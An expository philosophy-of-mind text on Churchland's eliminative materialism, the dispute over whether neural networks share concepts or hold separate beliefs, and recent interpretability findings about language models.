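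Vector coding also clarifies the level at which Paul Churchland expects to find the replacement for beliefs and desires. Functionalists had objected that single neurons are the wrong place to look for thoughts. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) agree that nobody will explain thinking directly in terms of single neurons. They expect the explanation to refer to networks and larger systems, whose properties researchers can then explain in terms of the level below.

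### Concepts, explanations and theories

Churchland proposes that a concept is a region of a state space organised around a prototype. A face-recognition network built by Garrison Cottrell and a colleague shows how several concepts can be arranged in one such space. According to Townsend, it had a grid of 64 by 64 input units, 256 hidden units and eight output units, and its training set contained 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures without faces. It identified 98 per cent of new photographs of the same people. With pictures of unfamiliar people and scenes, it always distinguished faces from other things and was right about a person's sex about 80 per cent of the time. The state space of its hidden units had one region for faces, divided into male and female parts, and another for everything else.

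On Churchland's view, explanation works in the same way. To understand something is to activate the right prototype in a well-trained network. A Japanese article on his view of theories, *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, gives two of his examples. Someone sees a cord sticking out of a bush, the prototype for a rat becomes active, and she realises that the cord is a tail. An astronomer who sees Jupiter as a soft, spinning body understands why it has stripes. A theory is a whole state space that learning has shaped. Two astronomers might have different spaces for the heavens, one with the earth at the centre and the other with the sun.

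The idea that we understand things by recognising typical cases fits identifying a rat by its tail better than it fits mechanics. To work out how fast a body will accelerate, we have to divide the force by the mass as well as recognise a typical case of pushing. Churchland can say that people learn to calculate as they learn any other skill, but he then has to explain how networks that use vector coding handle symbols and rules.

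The account does better with memory, which Churchland had accused folk psychology of failing to explain. McCauley lists several advantages. Recall is fast because a cue activates the right pattern directly, so the brain does not have to search through a list of sentences. Performance declines gradually with damage or age because each piece of knowledge is spread over many connections.

Churchland locates a person's long-term knowledge in the weights of the connections between neurons. Two people may have very different weights and still divide their state spaces in much the same way, and he thinks this is why they react to the world alike. But because their weights differ, the same new experience may change them in different ways. Knowing how someone's state space is divided may be enough to predict what they will do today, but he thinks we need the weights to predict how their concepts will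 change.

He also suggests that the main purpose of thinking may be the "ever more finely tuned administration of the organism's behavior" rather than reaching true sentences. This lets him criticise folk psychology without calling it false, by saying that it guides us badly compared with what neuroscience could offer. But people who use folk psychology manage to find each other at airports and keep their appointments, so until a rival does better, it looks rather good by this standard.

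The regions that researchers find in these networks often correspond to familiar categories, such as colours, faces, vowels and consonants. This does not bring back the common-sense view of the mind, because these are categories of things in the world, and an eliminativist can accept that there are vowels while denying that there are beliefs.

### Whether two brains can share a concept

In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland's account makes it impossible to say when two people have the same concept. If a concept is a position in a state space, two people can share it only if they share the space. But the dimensions of Anna's space are her neurons. Her neighbour has different neurons, and probably a different number of them, so coordinates in her space do not specify a point in his.

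Churchland could appeal to what the dimensions stand for, such as sweetness or the width of a nose, and his early examples encouraged this reading. But he would then have to explain what makes a dimension in one brain stand for the same thing as a dimension in another, which again raises the question of sameness of meaning.

By 1998 Churchland had a different answer, which was that a point gets its content partly from causal links with the world and partly from its position relative to other points in the same space. If peach lies close to apricot and far from coffee in two brains, it does not matter which neurons produce the pattern. Similarly, two maps of a city can show the same distances between its churches even if one is upside down.

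Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned this answer into a measurement. They give the same stimuli to two networks and record the activation vector that each stimulus produces in the hidden units. Within each network, they calculate the distance between every pair of vectors. For stimuli i and j in a network with n hidden units, the distance is:

> d(i, j) = √[(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + (xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + … + (xᵢₙ − xⱼₙ)²]

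Here xᵢ₁ is the activity of the first hidden unit in response to stimulus i. With m stimuli there are m(m − 1)/2 distances. Let a stand for the distances in one network, b for the matching distances in the other, and ā and b̄ for their averages. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between the two lists:

> r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

The score is 1 when the two sets of distances have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 when they have no linear relation. If the distances between three stimuli are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 2, 4 and 6 in another, the score is 1, because the second arrangement is an enlarged copy of the first. Rotating the space doesn't change the score, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

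### Networks that classify colours

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, so they compared the networks to species with different sense organs. The "real" encoding gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals, and the "binary" encoding gave the same intensities in ones and zeros. The "gaussian" encoding represented each intensity by a bump of activity spread over five units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, but the list was in order of colour, so the number still gave some indication of the answer.

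In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding but different starting weights, and above 0.8 between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units could not learn the task, but those with three to ten arranged the colours almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.934 among networks that shared an encoding. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different senses and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways. They defended the same conclusion in a longer paper in 2000.

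The results are strong for networks that differ in size and starting weights, and this answers part of the objection. Two brains do not need matching neurons to arrange things in the same way. The evidence about different senses is much weaker. Before any training, the real and gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them, so these three encodings were already similar. Only the sequential encoding was very different. In the second experiment, networks with the real and sequential encodings had a correlation of only about 0.3, although both kinds had learned to name the colours. Laakso and Cottrell think that shorter training probably explains the low figure.

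Later tests suggest that the task matters too. Townsend trained a wide range of new networks. Those that classified colours developed consistent arrangements, which also matched human judgments of colour. The arrangements varied among networks that recognised faces, and some of these networks were accurate without placing similar faces close together. If people's brains vary in the same way, two people could be equally good at recognising their friends and still count, on the distance measure, as having different concepts of them.

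### Similar arrangement and same meaning

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that Churchland has shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but not that those states mean similar things. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. It is hard to say whether the two have similar concepts of a rock. Their disagreement would lower the similarity score given by the distance measure, since rocks would lie closer to animals in one person's space than in the other's. But the measure does not determine how low the score must be for the concepts to count as different.

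They also doubt that similarity could replace sameness. The law that predicts Anna's behaviour applies only if she wants the very thing she believes the umbrella will bring about. If she wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will do something similar, such as keep her warm, the law predicts nothing. Fodor and Lepore give the example of imitation diamonds, which people make as similar as possible to real ones but hardly anyone wants instead.

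An eliminativist can answer that he never promised to save that law. Fodor and Lepore expect Churchland to say this, and they reply that he is asking them to give up a theory with known problems for one whose benefits he cannot yet list. They also complain that he sometimes defends similarity of meaning and sometimes seems to doubt that meaning exists. The complaint is fair, because he has to explain why similar distances make for similar content if he wants two brains to share concepts, but he has no need to show that they can share them if he gives up meaning altogether.

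Francisco Calvo Garzón raised another difficulty in 2003: people learn from different examples in different orders, so their state spaces will almost never have exactly the same arrangement. Two people might agree about which animals are dogs and still get a low similarity score because one of them was bitten as a child and places dogs nearer to wolves. Nicholas Shea avoids this problem by assigning content to clusters of points instead of to the distances between them. As Townsend explains the proposal, a cluster represents whatever category it is most closely associated with. Anna and her neighbour share the concept of a dog if each has a cluster for dogs, wherever the cluster lies. Shea's proposal makes concepts much easier to share, but it gives up Churchland's idea that a concept's place among other concepts is part of its content.

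### Comparing brains and AI models

In the 1960s, long before the dispute with Fodor and Lepore, the psychologist Roger Shepard was turning similarities into maps on which similar things lie close together. Comparing such arrangements is now nearly routine. Neuroscientists use a method called representational similarity analysis, which also compares lists of distances. They can show the same pictures to a person in a brain scanner and to an AI model, then check whether both treat the same pictures as alike. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the field "hopelessly replete" with rival measures. It names another measure, linear centred kernel alignment, as the usual choice in machine learning, and says that researchers still have not agreed on what makes two neural systems alike.

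In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues found evidence that separately trained models can arrange things in similar ways. They studied models that turn a text into a vector, and built a system that translates one model's vectors into another's. They never gave the system both models' vectors for the same text, so it had to find the match from the way each model arranged its vectors. This would be impossible if vectors from different networks had nothing in common. But the models were all trained on human writing, so the shared structure may come from the writing and need not appear in creatures that learn in other ways.

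High scores can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who compare brains with artificial networks have reached contradictory results partly because they draw mistaken conclusions about mechanism from similarity scores. For example, suppose the three stimuli from the earlier example are a small red ball, a medium orange ball and a large yellow ball. One network responds only to colour and places them 1, 2 and 3 units apart. Another responds only to size and places them 2, 4 and 6 units apart. The score is a perfect 1, although neither network represents anything that the other does. The difference would show only if the experimenter included a stimulus such as a large red ball.

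In *The topology of representational geometry* (2025), Brown and Farivar criticise the usual analysis on other grounds. They argue that comparing distances pair by pair cannot capture the overall shape of a state space, so they examine it with topology, the mathematics of shape and connectedness. Colours show why shape might matter. Hues form a loop, with red shading into orange, yellow, green, blue and purple and then back into red. If one network closed the loop and another left a gap between purple and red, most of the distances could still agree, but only the first would represent purple as a neighbour of red.

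## Whether neural networks contain beliefs

A brain could represent the world by activation vectors and still have beliefs, in which case vector coding would not support eliminative materialism. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave the most precise argument that such a brain would have no beliefs. Connectionism is the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple, connected units. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that if a certain kind of connectionist model is right about human memory, then people have no beliefs. They do not claim that the models are right, and they point out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can reject the models instead.

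### Propositional modularity

The argument's first premise is that folk psychology takes beliefs and desires to be separate inner states, each with its own content and each able to cause behaviour by itself. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity.

We treat beliefs as separate when we say, for example, that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts this premise with the slight correction that beliefs come and go in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him.

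The case of Alice shows what it means for each state to cause behaviour by itself. Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant. She believes that she can send email from her office and that her assistant is there, so either desire could take her to the office. According to common sense, it is possible that only her desire to see her assistant made her go, although her desire to send email would have been enough if the assistant had been away. An employer who had both a lawful and an unlawful ground for dismissing someone may have to answer the same kind of question in court.

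Older models of memory allow for this distinction. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one proposition without changing the others, or check whether a particular search activated it.

### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, that does not work this way. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They used backpropagation to train the network on ten true sentences, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly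 accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

The network has 68 connections, and many of them contribute to every answer. It stores each sentence across many connection weights, which also help to store other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues argue that when the network classifies "Dogs have fur" as true, it makes no sense to ask whether its record of "Cats have fur" contributed, because no separate part of the network is that record.

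They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would add one node. Network B's weights differed from Network A's throughout, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained Network B separately instead of teaching Network A the extra sentence, and networks that learn the same sentences from different starting weights also differ throughout.

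Fodor suggested another way to put the point. Countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues claim that these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't pick out a kind of thing that scientists could state laws about. Laakso and Cottrell's later work on colour networks makes the claim that such networks have nothing in common less secure, since networks with different weights can have almost identical arrangements of hidden-unit activity patterns. But they compared whole arrangements and did not look for a single stored proposition.

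Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies only to networks that spread information over many weights and whose individual hidden units have no clear meaning. In some other networks, one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, and a strong connection between them can count as the belief that dogs have fur. For the argument to apply, the network must also be a theory of thinking itself. A network that only describes the hardware on which a more orderly system of beliefs runs is compatible with those beliefs existing.

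### Patterns and dispositions

Several critics, including Cottrell, proposed that the network's beliefs are its patterns of activity. "Dogs have fur" produces the vector (21, 75, 73, 12) in Network A's hidden units, and each sentence has its own point in the units' state space. This is the obvious proposal for anyone who accepts Churchland's account of representation.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs outlast patterns of activity. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A person also has thousands of beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Critics then suggested that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the right pattern when the question comes up. A network can have many dispositions at once, but they all depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one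 to be active while another is inactive.

Egan answers that lasting beliefs and active ones need not be the same kind of state. The weights might account for lasting beliefs, and patterns of activity for active ones. Theories that posit sentences in the head need a similar division, because no system has room for a separate sentence for everything a person believes. Egan's answer removes the objection about how long patterns last, but it doesn't explain what it would be for one of Alice's lasting desires, and not the other, to send her to the office.

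### Whether beliefs must be separate parts

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, take Ramsey and colleagues' argument to assume that when the units and connections that store one representation are active, every other representation stored in them is active too. Their counterexample is what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. A defender of the argument can object that whatever acts separately in such a network is not truly distributed. But Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a network might have a hidden system of separate codes, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

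The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a test that does not require finding separate parts. On this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. If you see a car crash and call the emergency services, your belief about the crash passes, but your belief that cats have fur does not. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) with the example of Inspector Clouseau, who suspects a butler. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Suppose thinking of the train leads him to conclude that the butler is lying. Without his belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then fail Clark's test even though it led to his conclusion.

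Other critics reject the premise that folk psychology requires beliefs to be separate inner structures. Dennett treats beliefs as patterns in how a person is disposed to behave, which we pick out by treating the person as rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and John Heil think that Ramsey and colleagues read too much into folk psychology. Horgan, who thinks folk psychology assumes little, makes the same objection with George Graham. Egan takes a middle position. She thinks ordinary people do regard beliefs as inner causes, since "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" looks like any other causal explanation. But she denies that people have any view about what these causes are made of. Children can competently attribute beliefs by six or seven, with no opinion about how brains store them.

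She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if biochemists have no use for the complicated structure that makes it up. The example does not help her much, because biologists have traced the disease to a change in a single letter of DNA, which is about as separate as a cause can be.

Egan is right that a cause need not be in one place. Alice's brain could differ between the case where she goes to see her assistant and the case where she goes to send email, even if the difference is spread over millions of neurons. But if nothing in her brain differs, common sense is wrong to treat these as two cases. Ramsey and colleagues showed that Network A has no obvious part for each sentence, but they did not rule out that some analysis could find such a difference.

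### How wrong a theory must be

If no such difference exists, folk psychology would be wrong about something important, but beliefs might still exist, just as weight and motion do despite the errors of common-sense physics. In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon admitted that deciding whether a mistaken theory's entities exist was a judgment call. A year later, Stich argued that in such cases there is usually no correct answer.

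His argument is about reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. On a simple description theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything folk psychology says about beliefs. If a few errors in folk psychology are enough to show that nothing fits, eliminativism is true but trivial, because nearly every theory contains errors and the same standard would rule out most of the things we now believe in. On a causal-historical theory, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, however wrong they were about it. William Lycan used this theory to argue that beliefs could exist even if folk psychology were very wrong about them. But then it is hard to see why phlogiston doesn't also exist, as a badly misdescribed form of oxygen.

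In the joint paper, Stich assumed that the correct theory of reference lay somewhere between these two. He later came to think that a theory of reference only describes our intuitions about what words refer to, and that we have no clear intuitions when a theory is seriously wrong. To check this, he suggests taking a theory one accepts, imagining its claims replaced one at a time, and asking at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. Most people he has tried this on eventually lose any clear sense of the answer. On this view, if folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists say, "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false.

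Stich admits that he lacks the data to establish this. Our intuitions are also sometimes clear, since almost everyone agrees that there is no phlogiston. He needs belief to be an unclear case, and it may well be, because even the networks that worry him store information and use it to produce answers.

Stich has a second argument, which would apply even if the question had an answer. Many different relations could connect words to things, and the one we call reference stands out only because it fits our intuitions. "Believes that it is raining" might refer to nothing and still stand in a very similar relation to many people. Stich sees no reason to care which of these relations holds. He cares about how much of folk psychology a better science would contradict.

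### Revising belief

We could change our idea of beliefs rather than keep it as it is or drop beliefs altogether. Philosophers call this view revisionary materialism. John Bickle and Patricia Churchland point out that scientists have often reworked a flawed theory's concepts. For Network A, revising our idea of beliefs might mean keeping the claim that a system can have the information that dogs have fur and act on it, but giving up the claim that this information is a separate state. We could still say what Alice wants and believes, but we might have to stop asking which of her two desires made her go to the office.

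Paul Churchland never ruled out an outcome short of complete elimination. In *Matter and Consciousness*, he described smooth reduction and complete elimination as the two ends of a spectrum, and wondered whether "revisionary materialism" might be a better name for his view. He still expected the outcome to be closer to elimination. McCauley says that Churchland's 1989 book "relaxes his eliminativism at various points". One was his reduction of sensations to patterns of activity. In 1979 he had seemed to forecast an end to the study of how we ought to reason, but by 1989 he wanted neuroscience to transform it. He still used the concept of truth, and he occasionally acknowledged that folk psychology might have some connections with the sciences of behaviour.

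McCauley reports that Churchland remained unsympathetic to folk psychology and still expected neuroscience to replace most of it. He became more moderate about sensations and norms than about propositional attitudes such as beliefs and desires.

### Attitudes in language models

Philosophers now ask the same questions about language models, which are far larger networks trained to predict text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers explain these systems by their attitudes to propositions, because knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it might represent either as a goal or as a fact. He sets researchers the long-term task of building a "thought logger", which would take a full description of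 a system's computations and list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers concedes to the Churchlands that belief and desire are crude, vague categories that more precise ones may replace. He therefore proposes "generalized" attitudes, which need not involve a mind or have the structure of a sentence. By this standard, even a thermostat has a goal. He thinks explanations of people and AI systems will always need something like goals and models of the world. This is close to the revisionary position, and it has the same weakness as the alchemist's defence of his spirits. If a thermostat qualifies, then finding generalized attitudes in a brain or a language model tells us little about whether it has what we ordinarily call beliefs. Attributing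 these attitudes to a system is informative only when researchers specify which ones it has and what they do.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, start from the fact that many people already describe language models as believing and wanting things. They treat this habit as evidence of what our concepts of belief and desire cover, although further findings could overturn it. Scientists decided that kelp is not a plant, but they still used the everyday category to work out which natural group "plant" picks out. In the same way, a theory that denies beliefs to language models should explain why so many people go wrong. Saying that the models only predict the next word is not enough, because predicting the next word of an argument may require reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues limit their claim to states such as belief, which require little on some theories,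 and are more cautious about consciousness.

Churchland could reply that people once sincerely said the wind was angry. Grzankowski and colleagues allow for such cases, and accept that eliminativism might be warranted if everyday descriptions of language models turned out to be thoroughly mistaken. One of the undemanding theories they mention also brings back much of propositional modularity, because it defines a belief as an inner state with a particular content and the right causal powers. Researchers can test whether a language model has such states.

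### Finding and changing single states

Researchers now have much better tools for finding the hidden codes that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-describe the model's activity using only a few units at a time. Chalmers reports that the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at any moment. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. So a network can have identifiable codes even when its individual hidden units have no clear meaning. But most of these codes were for concepts, and having a code for the bridge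 does not amount to having a belief about it.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found something closer to single propositions in a neural network. They trained the network to play the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. One probe detected whether there was a black piece on square e4. When the researchers changed the activity from the pattern for a black piece there to that for a white one, the network chose moves that fit a board with a white piece on e4.

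Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that to count as a representation, an inner state must carry information that the system can use, using that information must enable reliable behaviour, and the state itself must play a causal part in that behaviour. The Othello result fits these conditions well, though Yetman leaves open whether such representations are beliefs. The result also fits much of propositional modularity, since the researchers found a state with a specific content, changed it, and saw the behaviour change to match. However, the state lasts only as long as the current position, so it is more like noticing where a piece is than believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials.

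A network's lasting knowledge is in its weights, where the evidence for separate beliefs is weaker. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled its activity for the tower's name, so that it no longer produced "Paris". They then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Apart from the final step before the output, activity in certain middle layers mattered most. After they adjusted a middle layer, the model generated text that placed the tower in Rome, including advice to fly there to see it.

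Chalmers notes that the change did not work in reverse, although it looks like changing one belief and letting its consequences follow. When told that Rome has a tower and asked for its name, the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could normally answer both questions, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief. Their method also needs a separate search for each fact, and a layer that matters for one fact may store many others.

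Some AI systems keep their beliefs as separate items because programmers built them that way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe agents that combine a language model with a file of memories and plans written in English. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and used their suggestions. Anyone could delete a single sentence from such a file. The program also selects which memories to pass to the model, so a memory it leaves out has no direct influence on the plan. But if it passes on two memories that each favour the same plan, we have Alice's case again, and the answer depends on what happens inside the network.
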